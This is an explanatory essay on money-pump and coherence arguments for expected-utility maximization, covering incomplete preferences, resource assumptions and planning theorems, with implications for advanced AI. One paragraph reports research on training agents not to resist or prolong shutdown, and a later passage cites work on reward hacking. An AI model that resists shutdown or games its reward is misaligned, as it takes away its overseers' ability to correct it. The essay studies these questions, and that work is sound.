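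The distribution of wealth in a market depends on its history. If peppers became more valuable last year, people who held them then have more influence on the market now. Wentworth calls this distribution hidden state, meaning an internal variable that changes as the system makes choices and affects its later choices. He compares it to a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences become consistent once we split "New York" into two states, one for each route. The traveller can't move directly between those states, so has no preference between them. Similarly, the traders in a market never spontaneously hand Alice's wealth to Bob.

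Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. One exception is a group whose members would all spend an extra dollar in the same way. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that such a group's total demand depends only on its total income. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition, because she spends two-thirds of her budget on peppers and he spends one-third.

Soares replied that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. A market's preferences can depend on who owns what, and its behaviour looks erratic only to someone who looks at the totals. This is a fair answer to the argument from hidden state, but Wentworth had another example. Someone offers the market a deal in which Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms, and Alice refuses. The next deal would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob, and Bob refuses. Together the deals would have given Alice 2 more peppers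 and left Bob with the same number of mushrooms, so the market passed up a sure gain even when outcomes include who owns what.

Soares thought that sufficiently clever traders would accept both deals, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper and each would be one pepper better off. Wentworth said this changed his mind somewhat, but added that the pancreas and the thalamus would not respond to an argument by making side deals over the body's energy. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. By then they disagreed mostly about which kind of system is more informative about advanced AI.

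### Would the members sign a contract?

In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell turned Soares's kind of reply into a general argument against stable incomplete preferences. They argued that committee members who can make binding agreements have a reason to give up their vetoes.

Say the pizza committee has one pizza a week and receives one offer for it. When it has mushroom, someone offers it pepperoni plus 20 cents. When it has pepperoni, someone offers it mushroom plus $1. With the valuations above, the members' gains and losses in dollars are:

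| Offer | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni and $0.20 for mushroom | +2.20 | −0.80 |
| Mushroom and $1.00 for pepperoni | −1.00 | +2.00 |

A different member vetoes each offer, so the committee never trades. If the two offers are equally common, a contract to accept both is worth an average of 60 cents a week to each member, so both should sign it.

Now suppose the first offer comes in 80% of weeks. A contract to accept everything would give the pepperoni lover an average of $1.56 a week and cost the mushroom lover 24 cents, so the mushroom lover won't sign. The repair is to accept the first offer only with some probability q. The mushroom lover's average gain is then

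0.2 × 2.00 − 0.8 × 0.80 × q = 0.40 − 0.64q

The mushroom lover's gain falls continuously from 40 cents when q is 0 to a loss of 24 cents when q is 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it must be zero somewhere in between. This happens at q = 62.5%, where the pepperoni lover still gains 90 cents a week. With q slightly lower, both gain. At 50%, for instance, the pepperoni lover gets 68 cents and the mushroom lover 8 cents.

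Contracts like this exist whenever the committee's refusals imply different rates of exchange between the members' gains. Once the members have signed every contract that helps them both, only one rate can remain, and the committee accepts or refuses each trade as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. These weights are the supporting weights of an efficient choice. The theorem about such weights requires a convex option set, and the random acceptance makes the set convex. On this argument, an agent with incomplete preferences would make them complete because it wants more of what it already values.

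Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged several weaknesses in the argument. It assumes that the members share the same beliefs. If each expects the offers they like to be common, both may sign a contract that no single set of probabilities and weights would justify. It also assumes that the members aren't myopic, since a member who cares only about this week's pizza will still use the veto this week. The members also need to know roughly which offers are coming, because they can't write terms for an offer that none of them has thought of.

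It is also unclear how the argument applies to an agent that has no members. Wentworth expected a single agent to commit itself to whatever its imagined members would have agreed on, but wrote that he had never worked through the mathematics.

### Planning without a complete ranking

Thornley defends incomplete preferences with a rule for avoiding losses. An agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it considers worse than that option. In the earlier two-job example, a worker who turns down job A with a $100 bonus may then take job B, but not job A without the bonus.

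Gustafsson rejects this defence. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he argues that rationality requires complete preferences, relying on the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still available. The bonus is no longer available when the worker makes the second choice. Plain A isn't worse than any remaining option, so on Gustafsson's view the worker has no reason to rule it out.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley separates the claim that agents are rationally required to satisfy a condition from the claim that advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Gustafsson defends the first claim, but predictions about AI depend on the second. A machine can keep a list of the offers it has refused, whether or not that is rational in Gustafsson's sense. Thornley also points out that the conclusion of a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it rests on substantive assumptions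 that might be false.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general answer, with proofs. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. The agent is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit it to. These two properties correspond closely to non-exploitability and taking sure gains.

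Petersen's agent compares whole plans, each of which says what to do in every situation that might arise. It discards any plan that is worse than another available plan and picks any of the rest. When it reconsiders later, it again rules out plans that were worse than an acceptable alternative earlier. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule is opportunistic, even under uncertainty. The result holds if the agent works backwards from the end of the decision tree, or if it adopts a plan and sticks to it. It also holds if the agent chooses afresh at each step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

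For the pizza committee, the plan "refuse everything" is worse for both members than the plan in the contract. A planner with the same incomplete preferences would therefore reject "refuse everything" at the start, without deciding how much pepperoni is worth in mushrooms. Petersen thinks Wentworth and Lorell reached a different conclusion because their agent looks only one step ahead and keeps a default option unless it prefers something else.

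Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks one of several acceptable plans. From then on, the agent behaves as if it had whichever complete preferences fit that plan. If we want to know what a machine will do, we should care about what it ends up choosing, not what else it was permitted to choose.

Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. Suppose an agent can compare A with A+, a slightly better version of A, but can't compare either with B. Offered all three, it might pick B today and A+ tomorrow, just as it might if it liked A+ and B equally. But an agent that liked them equally would always pick B+, a slightly better version of B, when offered A+, B and B+. This agent may still pick A+, because it can't compare A+ with B+ either. If it does, no complete ranking fits both sets of choices.

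This difference in behaviour is real, but it shows up only across separate decisions. Within a single plan, Wentworth is largely right. If the agent can randomize, its plans form a convex set, and the plan it picks has supporting weights. An observer who watched it carry out that plan could describe the agent as a maximizer. But two identical agents could pick plans with different weights without either wasting anything, and the weights that fit an agent's past trades needn't fit its next plan. So even if the resource argument shows that such an agent will look like a maximizer, someone who knows all its preferences may be unable to predict which weights its choices will fit.

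Petersen also considers choices the agent did not foresee. If new choices appear but the possible results stay the same, the agent keeps all its freedom to pick between results it can't compare. If new results appear too, it may sometimes have to favour one of two results it can't compare, but only to a limited extent. Suppose we can sort the results into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but no two in different classes. Then at least one result in each class remains open to it, however many surprises there are.

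Complete preferences nevertheless have an advantage when an offer is unexpected. Petersen says that agents with and without complete preferences go wrong in the same kinds of situation, because the mistakes come from what the agent doesn't know. The two pizza offers are a counterexample. Suppose someone first offers to sell the agent an anchovy for $2.10, and the agent has no reason to expect another offer. An agent with a bid-ask gap may refuse, then refuse a later offer to buy an anchovy from it for $2.40, and so miss a gain of 30 cents. An agent with a single price of $2.25 accepts each offer when it comes, without foreseeing or remembering anything.

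Wentworth and Lorell have shown that an agent which protects the status quo often has a reason to stop doing so, at least if it can look ahead and bind itself, but not that it must adopt a complete ranking. Petersen has shown that careful planning can replace a complete ranking, but the planning takes foresight and memory that an agent with fixed prices doesn't need. This gives designers some reason to favour complete preferences in agents that face many small and unpredictable offers, and perhaps selection pressures favour them too. Incomplete preferences may still be worth the extra planning for other reasons.

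Thornley thinks it is worth giving something up to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. In a 2025 proposal, he suggests training them to prefer one possible future to another only if they run for the same length of time in both, so that they won't spend resources to change when they are shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in simple simulated grids called gridworlds. The agents learned to be nearly as useful as possible and showed almost no tendency to prolong or shorten their own runs.

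## Assumptions: what the resource has to be like

The proofs so far treat some good as money, and money has convenient properties that many goods lack. In 2022 Wentworth identified two of these properties. More money is better, other things equal, and amounts of money add across decisions, so an agent that pays $1 for one swap and $1 for the next has spent $2. He compared money to a measuring stick, since lengths along a line also add and a bigger number means a greater length.

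A rich agent can meet both conditions and still care less about its next dollar than a poor agent does, so adding up dollars is not the same as adding up satisfaction.

### More is better, and amounts add

The first condition fails for an agent that has more of the resource than it needs. Suppose a warehouse robot has 100 units of charge and needs 40 to finish its shift. It spends 10 units on each of three swaps and ends up back where it started, with 70 units left. This is a money pump by the usual definition, and no potential function fits the robot's prices. The robot didn't need the charge it lost, though, so neither it nor its designers have a reason to avoid the cycle. The theorem about money pumps and price lists is still true, but we can't expect this robot to be non-exploitable.

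The condition can also fail for an agent that compares itself with others. Someone who mainly wants to be richer than the neighbours may refuse $10 if the neighbours would get $20. The proof that the bid-ask gap is zero assumes that the agent takes sure gains in dollars, and we can't expect that of this person.

Amounts spent at different times can't be meaningfully added if the resource expires. Say a research group gets 100 hours on a shared computer cluster each week and loses any hours it doesn't use. In a quiet week it spends 10 hours on an extra test, but in the week before a deadline it won't spend 5 hours on the same test. These choices needn't be wasteful, because the group couldn't have saved hours from the quiet week. If the hours were dollars, it could have skipped the first test, bought the second and saved 5. Hours from different weeks are in effect different goods, so a positive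 sum around a cycle no longer shows a loss. The theorem on supporting weights still applies if the group can split its hours freely, but it gives a separate weight for each week's hours instead of a single weight for computing time.

Knowledge isn't additive either. A cook who gives the same recipe in exchange for each of three pizza swaps still has the recipe afterward and can repeat the cycle without losing anything.

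### Five further conditions

The proofs also use some conditions that people often leave out:

- The agent can trade the resource against every outcome.
- The resource is divisible.
- A unit of it is worth the same whichever outcome the agent has.
- The agent can go on paying.
- No outcome is beyond price.

A taboo on selling something breaks the first of these. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, one reader suggested that people may allow trade between sacred and secular values in one direction only. Suppose someone would pay up to $5,000 to recover a family heirloom but wouldn't sell it for any sum. A potential function must be at least $5,000 higher with the heirloom than without it, but the difference has no upper limit. Nobody can money-pump this person, yet the heirloom has no definite price. The owner would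 refuse to sell it for $8,000 even if they could certainly buy it back for $5,000. A missed gain is always smaller than the bid-ask gap, as shown earlier, but here the gap is infinite, so that result doesn't limit how much the owner can miss.

Taboos can be useful to an agent whose other preferences are inconsistent. Grace considers an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to it, then the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. The same problem arises for other goods, until the agent is in effect indifferent between everything it trades for money. If the agent never trades its heirlooms for money, the inconsistency can't affect how it values them.

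Divisibility matters because a preference can be worth less than the smallest coin. Suppose each swap in the pizza cycle is worth 0.3 cents to the agent. It won't pay a cent for any of them, so in whole cents all its prices are zero or less, and a potential function exists even though the agent's preferences are circular. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson suggests charging the agent a chance of losing a coin instead. A 25% chance of losing a cent costs 0.25 cents on average, so an agent that judges lotteries by their averages will accept all three swaps and lose an average of 0.75 cents per round. The exploiter may gain nothing but can't lose money.

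The value of a unit can depend on the outcome the agent has. Suppose an agent can live in a town or on an island where everything costs twice as much. With m dollars, its utility is m in the town and 10 + m/2 on the island, where the view makes up for some of the expense. The most it will pay to move to the island is then:

| Money it has in the town | Most it will pay to move |
|---|---|
| $10 | $10 |
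| $16 | $4 |
| $20 | $0 |
| $30 | −$10 (it must receive $10) |

This agent has a utility function over places and money and always prefers more money, so nobody can money-pump it. But it has no fixed price for the island, and no potential function over places alone can describe what it will pay. It only has a consistent ranking of combinations of place and money, as in the general case where prices depend on wealth.

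An agent also has to be able to pay the prices it would accept. Say an agent has $3 and a pepperoni pizza. It would pay up to $5 for a truffle pizza if it had the money, and it would then accept $4 to switch back. It would lose $1 each time around this cycle, so no potential function fits its prices. But a trader can collect at most $3 for the truffle pizza and has to pay $4 to buy it back, so the agent's lack of cash protects it from exploitation. Being non-exploitable therefore doesn't guarantee consistent prices for an agent with limited cash and no credit.

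Poverty is less protection when one payment is enough. Gustafsson describes a scheme that works on agents that look ahead. In pizza terms, the agent has pepperoni and knows that a trader will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Keep the pepperoni pizza for a fee of 50 cents.
2. Swap it for anchovy.
3. Swap it for mushroom.

The agent knows it would accept the third offer, since it prefers mushroom to pepperoni. So the second offer amounts to a choice between anchovy and mushroom, and the agent would take anchovy. That makes the first offer a choice between anchovy and a pepperoni pizza that costs 50 cents. The agent prefers the pepperoni, so it pays for a pizza it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

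The last condition is that no outcome matters infinitely more than another. Some people wouldn't accept any extra risk of sudden death in return for a second candy bar. Continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, rules out this preference, but a person who has it needn't ever be led into a sure loss of money. Gustafsson describes an agent that compares lotteries by the chance of the worst outcome, and looks at the next-worst outcome only if those chances are equal. This agent meets the other three conditions and no money pump can inflict a sure loss on it, yet it isn't an expected utility maximizer.

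Gustafsson's substitute for a money pump uses an agent that will pay a fixed sum for any chance of some prize, however small the chance. A trader can then collect the money and almost never have to hand over the prize. Gustafsson concedes that accepting this deal isn't a clear sign of irrationality if the agent really prefers the prize by an infinite amount.

At the opposite extreme, the pizza agent might care about toppings only when money is equal, so that it would never pay even the smallest amount for a better one. It would then keep trading around its circular preferences for free. Its prices are all zero, so a list that gives every topping the same value satisfies the theorem about money pumps. To exclude such agents, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another would pay at least something to get it.

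### Paying to go in circles

A traveller who flies from Paris to Rome to Athens and back to Paris has spent money and ended up in the same city. If the traveller enjoys flying, the money bought something, and we were wrong to list cities as the only outcomes. The online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* includes a more serious case, that of badly addicted gamblers who reportedly want the trance of playing and find a jackpot an unpleasant distraction. An observer who counts only winnings and losses would misunderstand what these gamblers are paying for.

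The same discussion sketches a test that could distinguish a hidden benefit from circular preferences. A rational agent that pays for a hidden benefit would look for cheaper ways to get it. So we could offer the traveller the round trip as a package, at a lower price than the separate flights. A traveller who likes flying should buy it, but one that merely has circular preferences among cities should refuse, because the package leaves it in the same city with less money. The test could fail if the agent enjoys choosing each leg separately.

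Without some test or restriction on when outcomes count as different, we could explain away any cycle. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If we count "home instead of the mountains" and "home instead of Rome" as different outcomes, his preferences have no cycle. Broome argues that this can't work every time, because then the rule against cycles would rule nothing out.

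### Is it a loss if the agent doesn't mind?

Even with the outcomes settled, Grace doubts that the agent has a reason to change. Losing money for nothing is bad for an agent with consistent preferences, but the pizza agent paid each dollar for something it considered an improvement. The lost money is equivalent both to losing some pizza it likes and to a series of pizza improvements it likes, so it is unclear why the agent should change because of the first comparison and ignore the second. It could just as well come to enjoy the payments, which would then be ordinary spending rather than waste.

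Critics and defenders agree that these arguments depend on what the agent cares about. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* defines a dominated strategy as one that is worse in some respect the agent cares about. Gustafsson writes that money has no special relationship to rationality, and that freely losing money is not irrational if you don't prefer to have more of it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise restricts the arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

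The usual reply is that the agent only has to be able to exchange the resource for something it wants, even if it doesn't want the resource for its own sake. The hospital administrator, for example, cares about dollars only because they save lives. This does help with Grace's question. The pizza agent has three preferences among toppings and a fourth for having more money with the same topping. They can't all belong to one ranking, and dropping any one of them would solve the problem. But if dollars also buy heating and train tickets, an agent that stops wanting dollars gives up those too. It gives up much less by dropping its preference for anchovy over mushroom.

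The reply assumes that most of the agent's preferences are consistent. If its preferences about heating and train tickets are inconsistent too, it has no reliable basis for judging what the lost dollars were worth. The reply also assumes that the agent can exchange the resource for other things it wants. For example, an agent that has stopped playing arcade games has no use for tokens that work only in one arcade.

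People do seem to have preferences stable enough for them to notice a losing cycle of trades. One reader of Grace's post describes a plausible cycle based on an example in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. You have won a prize and can have 5 lovely plates, those 5 plus 10 ugly ones, or 5 plates that are just OK. You choose the larger set over the 5 lovely plates because it has extra plates. You choose the OK plates over the larger set because their average quality is higher. Then you choose the 5 lovely plates over the OK ones. The reader expects that if someone charged you 25 cents for each switch, you would soon notice that you had the same plates as three switches ago and less money, and stop.

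The proposed explanation is that people can't hold a whole future in mind at once, so they notice different features in different comparisons. If you notice that two of your preferences conflict and resolve the conflict, you can satisfy all your preferences better. This is a guess about how minds like ours work, and a machine might not work the same way. But the same reader argues that designers who care about the future would not want an AI that considers all futures equally good, and would presumably avoid building one.

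Whatever a creature thinks about wasting energy, if it burns energy going in circles it has less for everything else, and creatures that don't do this may outcompete it. This is a reason to expect fewer wasteful creatures where energy is scarce and competition is strong, but it doesn't give the creature itself a reason to change.

### Finding resources in physics

Money is easy to recognize because people label it. Wentworth asked how we could find resources without labels. Given a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics, what program could we run on it to find all the resources, and what could we learn from the answer about the goals of any agents in that world? He considered this the main obstacle to a theory for identifying agents from physics alone.

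Some physical quantities, such as momentum and energy, add up across separate objects, but having more of them isn't always better. A spacecraft about to dock needs less momentum relative to the station. An agent can't waste total energy, because it is conserved, but it can waste energy in a form that does useful work. We seem to need to know what an agent is trying to do before we can tell which quantities are worth having.

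In an economy with money, we can define a resource as anything an agent can trade for known resources and never minds having more of. We can't apply this definition in a strange world, where we have no known resource to start from and have not yet found the agents. We would also have to specify where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins, because who owns a resource matters: energy that belongs to your enemy can make you worse off.

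Wentworth's own sketch of an answer is that resources are summaries that link otherwise nearly separate decisions. In a household, for example, what happens in the kitchen affects the garage mostly through the bank balance. Someone repairing the car needs to know how much money is left, not what was for dinner. On this view, an agent that is efficient in one area leaves itself as much freedom as possible in the others.

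This would explain why a single price works across so many choices, but the proposal still needs a way to pick out the summaries that give an agent more options when they increase. The temperature of a shared office, for example, also links the decisions of people who otherwise work separately, but nobody wants it to be as high as possible.

### Two defences of the resource assumption

Wentworth's first defence was that energy and money are useful for a very wide variety of goals. He argued that we care about systems that steer part of the world into a small set of states, and that a system that throws away energy and money probably won't be good at that. He described the argument as intuitive and qualitative, not mathematical.

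He gave the second defence in 2024, in the comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024). He argued that developers will train AI systems to be efficient with the resources developers care about, because the use of those resources is easy to measure. The developers choose the measure, so this defence avoids the problem of finding resources in physics.

How much it supports the theorems depends on the details of training. Suppose developers score a model on each task and subtract a fixed penalty for every second of computing time. An ideally trained model would use another second only if it expected the score to rise by more than the penalty, so it would have one exchange rate between score and time across all its tasks. If each task has its own time limit instead, unused seconds expire and the model need not have a common rate. Neither kind of training teaches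 the model to want more computing time for itself. A reader in the same discussion made the related objection that a system can have sensible preferences about a resource but leave many pairs of options unranked, and so not be a maximizer of anything.

Wentworth still thought the resource argument was "not wrong", but said he had moved away from it over the previous year or so. *A simple toy coherence theorem* and his earlier post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) use no resource and concern agents that plan for the distant future.

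### Doing without money

Philosophers have also tried to make the money pump argument without money. According to Levy, Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the trader is only a dramatic device. If an agent with circular preferences chooses from all three options at once, it will prefer another option to whichever one it takes. Levy replied that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone wants from a set of three. For example, Maurice can happily choose Rome from the full list, since nobody would think him a coward for it.

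A more ambitious attempt is *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026). The post asks why agents must prefer more money, and what happens if there is none around. It replaces the resource with two conditions on an agent that chooses among lotteries over a fixed, finite list of outcomes:

- Consequentialism: the agent's choice, which may be random, depends only on the ordered list of lotteries available.
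- Reflective stability: suppose the agent must appoint a successor before anyone knows which choice the successor will face. If one candidate would produce the same results as the agent in every case, the agent's appointment must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

The theorem is that a consequentialist agent is reflectively stable, however many cases its successor might face, if and only if it maximizes expected utility in a slightly extended sense. The pizza agent illustrates the proof. When offered two toppings, it picks mushroom over pepperoni, anchovy over mushroom, and pepperoni over anchovy. It must appoint a successor, and a fair coin will determine which choice the successor faces.

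In the first setup, heads means a choice between pepperoni and mushroom, and tails means a choice between mushroom and anchovy. A successor like the agent would pick mushroom and anchovy. A contrary successor would pick pepperoni and mushroom. In the second setup, heads means a choice between anchovy and pepperoni, and tails means mushroom whatever the successor does. The lotteries are:

| Setup | Successor like the agent | Contrary successor |
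|---|---|---|
| First | half mushroom, half anchovy | half mushroom, half pepperoni |
| Second | half mushroom, half pepperoni | half mushroom, half anchovy |

The agent faces the same two lotteries both times, and we can present them in the same order, so consequentialism requires the same choice in both setups. But reflective stability requires the anchovy lottery in the first and the pepperoni lottery in the second. The pizza agent can't meet both conditions, even though no one has charged it any money. The full proof extends this contradiction to every pattern of choice that isn't expected utility maximization, using a separating plane like the one used to obtain supporting weights.

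So the theorem does without money, partly by assuming things that the resource version was meant to derive. An agent that avoids losses despite incomplete preferences by remembering which offers it refused fails the first condition, because its choices depend on more than the current list. The post also takes probabilities as given, whereas de Finetti derived them from prices for bets.

Violating the second condition carries no penalty. An agent that appoints a different sort of successor may be quite satisfied with the appointment, and we learn only that its organization will behave differently in future. With money, we can say that an agent wastes 30 cents, or that a trader could have extracted only $2 from it. Here an agent is either stable or not, and the theorem doesn't measure how far it is from stability. In Wentworth's terms, this makes the theorem more like a representation theorem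 than a theorem about waste.

The conclusion is also weaker than the title suggests. The agent has a series of utility functions and uses each one only to break ties left by the earlier ones. It might put survival first and consider everything else only when the chances of survival are equal, so the result again allows outcomes that no amount of money can offset. Hammond's 1988 theorem, the subject of Grilo's post, also doesn't require money, and it yields ordinary expected utility only with an added continuity condition.

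Removing money also doesn't settle what the outcomes are. Someone still has to decide whether a traveller who flies in a circle has ended up with "Paris" or with "Paris after a nice trip". The post acknowledges that people choose their own successors no more often than they meet money pumps. It expresses the hope that something similar applies to thinking, because choosing a plan now is a bit like choosing the person who will act later. It then gives reasons for doubt. People can have preferences about the thoughts themselves, and thinking improves their predictions, so the probabilities don't stay fixed while they decide. Real agents also have to work out which lotteries they face, whereas the theorem takes the lotteries as given.

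## Models of planning: when can an environment reveal inconsistency?

A theorem can also do without money by assuming that the agent cares only about how its plan ends. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a world that is always in one of several states. At each step, the agent sees the whole state and chooses an action, and the two fully determine the next state. After a fixed number of steps, the world reaches its final state. Final states can differ in value, but earlier states and actions have no value in themselves.

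A policy specifies an action for every state at every time, including states the agent may never reach. If all final states are equally good, every policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell therefore set that case aside and ask whether any other values for the final states would make a given policy optimal.

### How the theorem works

Once we have values for the final states, we can work backwards to find what every earlier state is worth. Before the last step, a state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it. The same rule then gives the values one step earlier, and so on:

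V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t+1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach next from s

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest value.

In an example from the comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a building has a front door and a side door, and an agent can reach Prize Room A or Prize Room B from either. Suppose its policy is to go to Room A from the front door and Room B from the side door. The first choice is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if the reverse is true, so the policy is optimal only if the rooms have equal value.

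Now suppose the policy goes on to win a car in Room A and a boat in Room B. Under an optimal policy, a room is worth as much as the prize the policy gets from it, so the car and the boat must be equally good too. If other choices force the boat and a bicycle to be equally good, then so are the car and the bicycle. When equalities like these connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only if every final state is equally good.

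Wentworth and Lorell prove that no other policies fail in this way. If some final states remain unlinked, we can sort the final states into linked groups and order the groups so that the policy always ends in the highest group it can reach. Numbering the groups in that order gives values that aren't all equal and make the policy optimal.

The links don't have to come from direct reversals. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a system that exchanges a cookie for a carrot when it could keep the cookie, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If these are the only choices, it never reverses a choice between the same two foods, but the values must satisfy

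cookie ≥ pizza ≥ carrot ≥ cookie

and so all three are equal. To cover both cases, say that a policy picks x over y if, from some state, it ends at x when it could have ended at y. The policy is optimal only for uniform values exactly when we can get from any final state to any other by following a chain of these picks.

Whether the circle rules out maximization depends on how we treat ties. If an agent must choose at random between equally good options, then a system that always takes the carrot over the cookie must value the carrot strictly more, and no values fit the circle. The toy theorem requires only that the agent never pick a worse option over a better one. The three foods must then have equal value, but if a cake is also possible, the system may still be maximizing something, for example by taking the cake whenever it can.

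The pizza agent lost $3 by going in a circle. The system with the cookie loses nothing that we know it wants, and the theorem implies only that it isn't steering towards one of these foods rather than another. An agent can fail the test completely by doing nothing, even though no one could money-pump it. If it can move from any state to any other but always stays where it is, each state must be at least as good as all the rest, so they are all equal.

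### Value caches and the Bellman equation

An agent that plans by working backwards needs the values of later states every time it chooses, and calculating them afresh is slow. In a game from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. The possible moves are:

- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone.
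- Halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd.

A move that would take the number out of range does nothing, and the score depends only on the final number. There are about a million sequences of moves from each starting number, but only 1,000 combinations of number and turn. So a player can calculate the value of each combination once and store it in a table, called a cache.

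Suppose the score is simply the final number, and the player has 23 with two turns left. The player can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay at 23. With one turn left, these numbers are worth:

| Number with one turn left | What it can become | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 11, 21, 22 or 24 | 24 |
| 23 | 22, 23, 25 or 70 | 70 |
| 25 | 24, 27, 50 or 76 | 76 |
| 70 | 35, 69, 70 or 72 | 72 |

So 23 with two turns left is worth 76, the largest value in the table. The best move is to add 2, even though tripling would immediately give a much higher number. The Bellman equation for this game requires each stored value to equal the best value available one step later. Checking it at 23 requires looking at five entries. If the cache gives 80 for 23 with two turns left, at least one of the five is wrong, whatever the rest of the cache contains.

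The equation is the same whether a player wants a high or low number, because the player's goal affects only the values of the final numbers, and the rules of the game determine everything else. A wrong entry in the cache does harm if the player comes across it. For example, if the cache gave 25 a value of 60, the player would go to 70 instead and finish with 72 rather than 76. Wentworth thinks people pick up wrong entries too. Someone who hears that spreading the word about a cause is very important may do so without serving anything they ultimately want.

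Wentworth also says, too strongly, that a system whose stored values break the equation doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. If we doubled every value for the last turn and left the others alone, the equation would fail at 23, since 76 is not 152, but the player would make the same moves. The toy theorem avoids this problem because it tests choices rather than stored values.

### Keeping value away from the choice

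The theorem has no tradeable good, but it does need the value to be some distance from the choice. Suppose the player could also earn points along the way. A bonus of 4 points for moving from 23 to 25 with two turns left would make the suspicious entry of 80 correct. In general, any stored values satisfy the equation if each move from s to s′ earns

V(s, t) − V(s′, t+1)

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in any environment, every policy is optimal under some reward function. If the policy is deterministic, it can be the only optimal one. The triviality problem also arises if utility is defined over the whole course of events, as it is in *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians.

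Rewards at every step still restrict how an agent can rank policies it doesn't follow. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example with two states and four policies. Once we fix the order of one pair of policies, 12 strict rankings are possible, but only 6 of them come from any reward function. To find out an agent's ranking, though, we would have to offer it different sets of policies and see which it chose.

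According to one reply in the comments on the toy theorem, rewards can arrive at a few points before the end, as long as there is plenty of "empty space" between them. The theorem constrains the agent only in that space, so it would barely constrain Bob, a commenter's example of someone who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants always to act with honour. The theorem doesn't address whether AI systems will have mainly distant goals.

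### Worlds with one path to each state

Even when only final states have value, some environments can't reveal inconsistency. In the comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Steven Byrnes pointed out that every policy counts as consistent if the agent always starts in the same state and paths branch without ever rejoining. We can assign a value of 1 to the final state the agent reaches and 0 to all others, which makes its path the best one. Off that path, every final state it can still reach is worth 0, so no choice there is a mistake. Wentworth replied that this was "technically correct."

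We can turn the building with two doors into such a world by including the door the agent used in each state. "Room A by the front door" and "Room A by the side door" are then different states, and so are the two versions of Room B. The agent never faces the same choice twice, and its policy may be optimal for someone who likes walking straight ahead.

Whether an environment can reveal an inconsistency depends on how its states' menus overlap, where a state's menu is the set of final states the agent can still reach from it. In a tree, two menus either have nothing in common or one contains the other. If one contains the other, the agent can reach the final states on the smaller menu only through the later choice. It therefore can't pick final state x over y at the earlier point and y over x at the later one, because the earlier pick depends on what it will do later.

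An inconsistency can appear only if the same alternatives recur at choice points that don't settle each other in this way. The same pair may appear on two menus, or several menus may overlap in a circle, as with the cookie, carrot and pizza. For a policy to fail completely, the circles must join all the final states. The policy must then pick each final state over something else at least once, so a world with N final states needs at least N choice points.

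We also need to observe several runs to detect inconsistency. All the choices in a single run lead to the same final state, so we can always describe the agent as wanting that state most. If we watch the agent enter the building only once, we learn nothing about its consistency. Three swaps in a row were enough with the pizza agent because we had assumed that it would rather have $10 than $7 with the same pizza.

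A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* noted that researchers often treat the text so far as a language model's state and each new token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. Because the text keeps its whole history, paths that diverge never reach the same state again, so every language model passes the consistency test. To find a contradiction, an experimenter must first decide that two different prompts offer the same alternatives.

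The stakes must also vary. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) studies agents that are unsure of the probabilities they face, and compares sticking to a plan with deciding afresh at each step. A fixed set of rewards can hide a defect in such an agent, either because one action wins by a large margin or because the rewards don't differ in a way that would expose it. The paper's condition for full consistency therefore covers every bounded set of rewards and allows for extra choices between a safe action and a risky one. Similarly, if an agent's prices are inconsistent by 10 cents, we won't notice as long as every offer it gets is good or bad by at least a dollar.

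### Do the final states replace the resource?

In *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, keith_wynroe objected that the theorem only seems to do without a resource. A preference about the path an agent takes usually corresponds to some difference in the final state, so almost any preference could count as a preference about final states unless we consider only the differences that interest us. On this view, the theorem depends on choosing which differences count, just as earlier arguments depended on choosing the resource. keith_wynroe also thought that a theorem which starts by assigning values to final states assumes most of what a coherence theorem is supposed to derive from preferences.

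Wentworth answered that the theorem needs only a notion of space and time, so that we can talk about things far away. He considers this a much weaker assumption than a notion of resources. He starts from values on distant states because he wants to know what a system's policy must be like if it is optimizing something distant.

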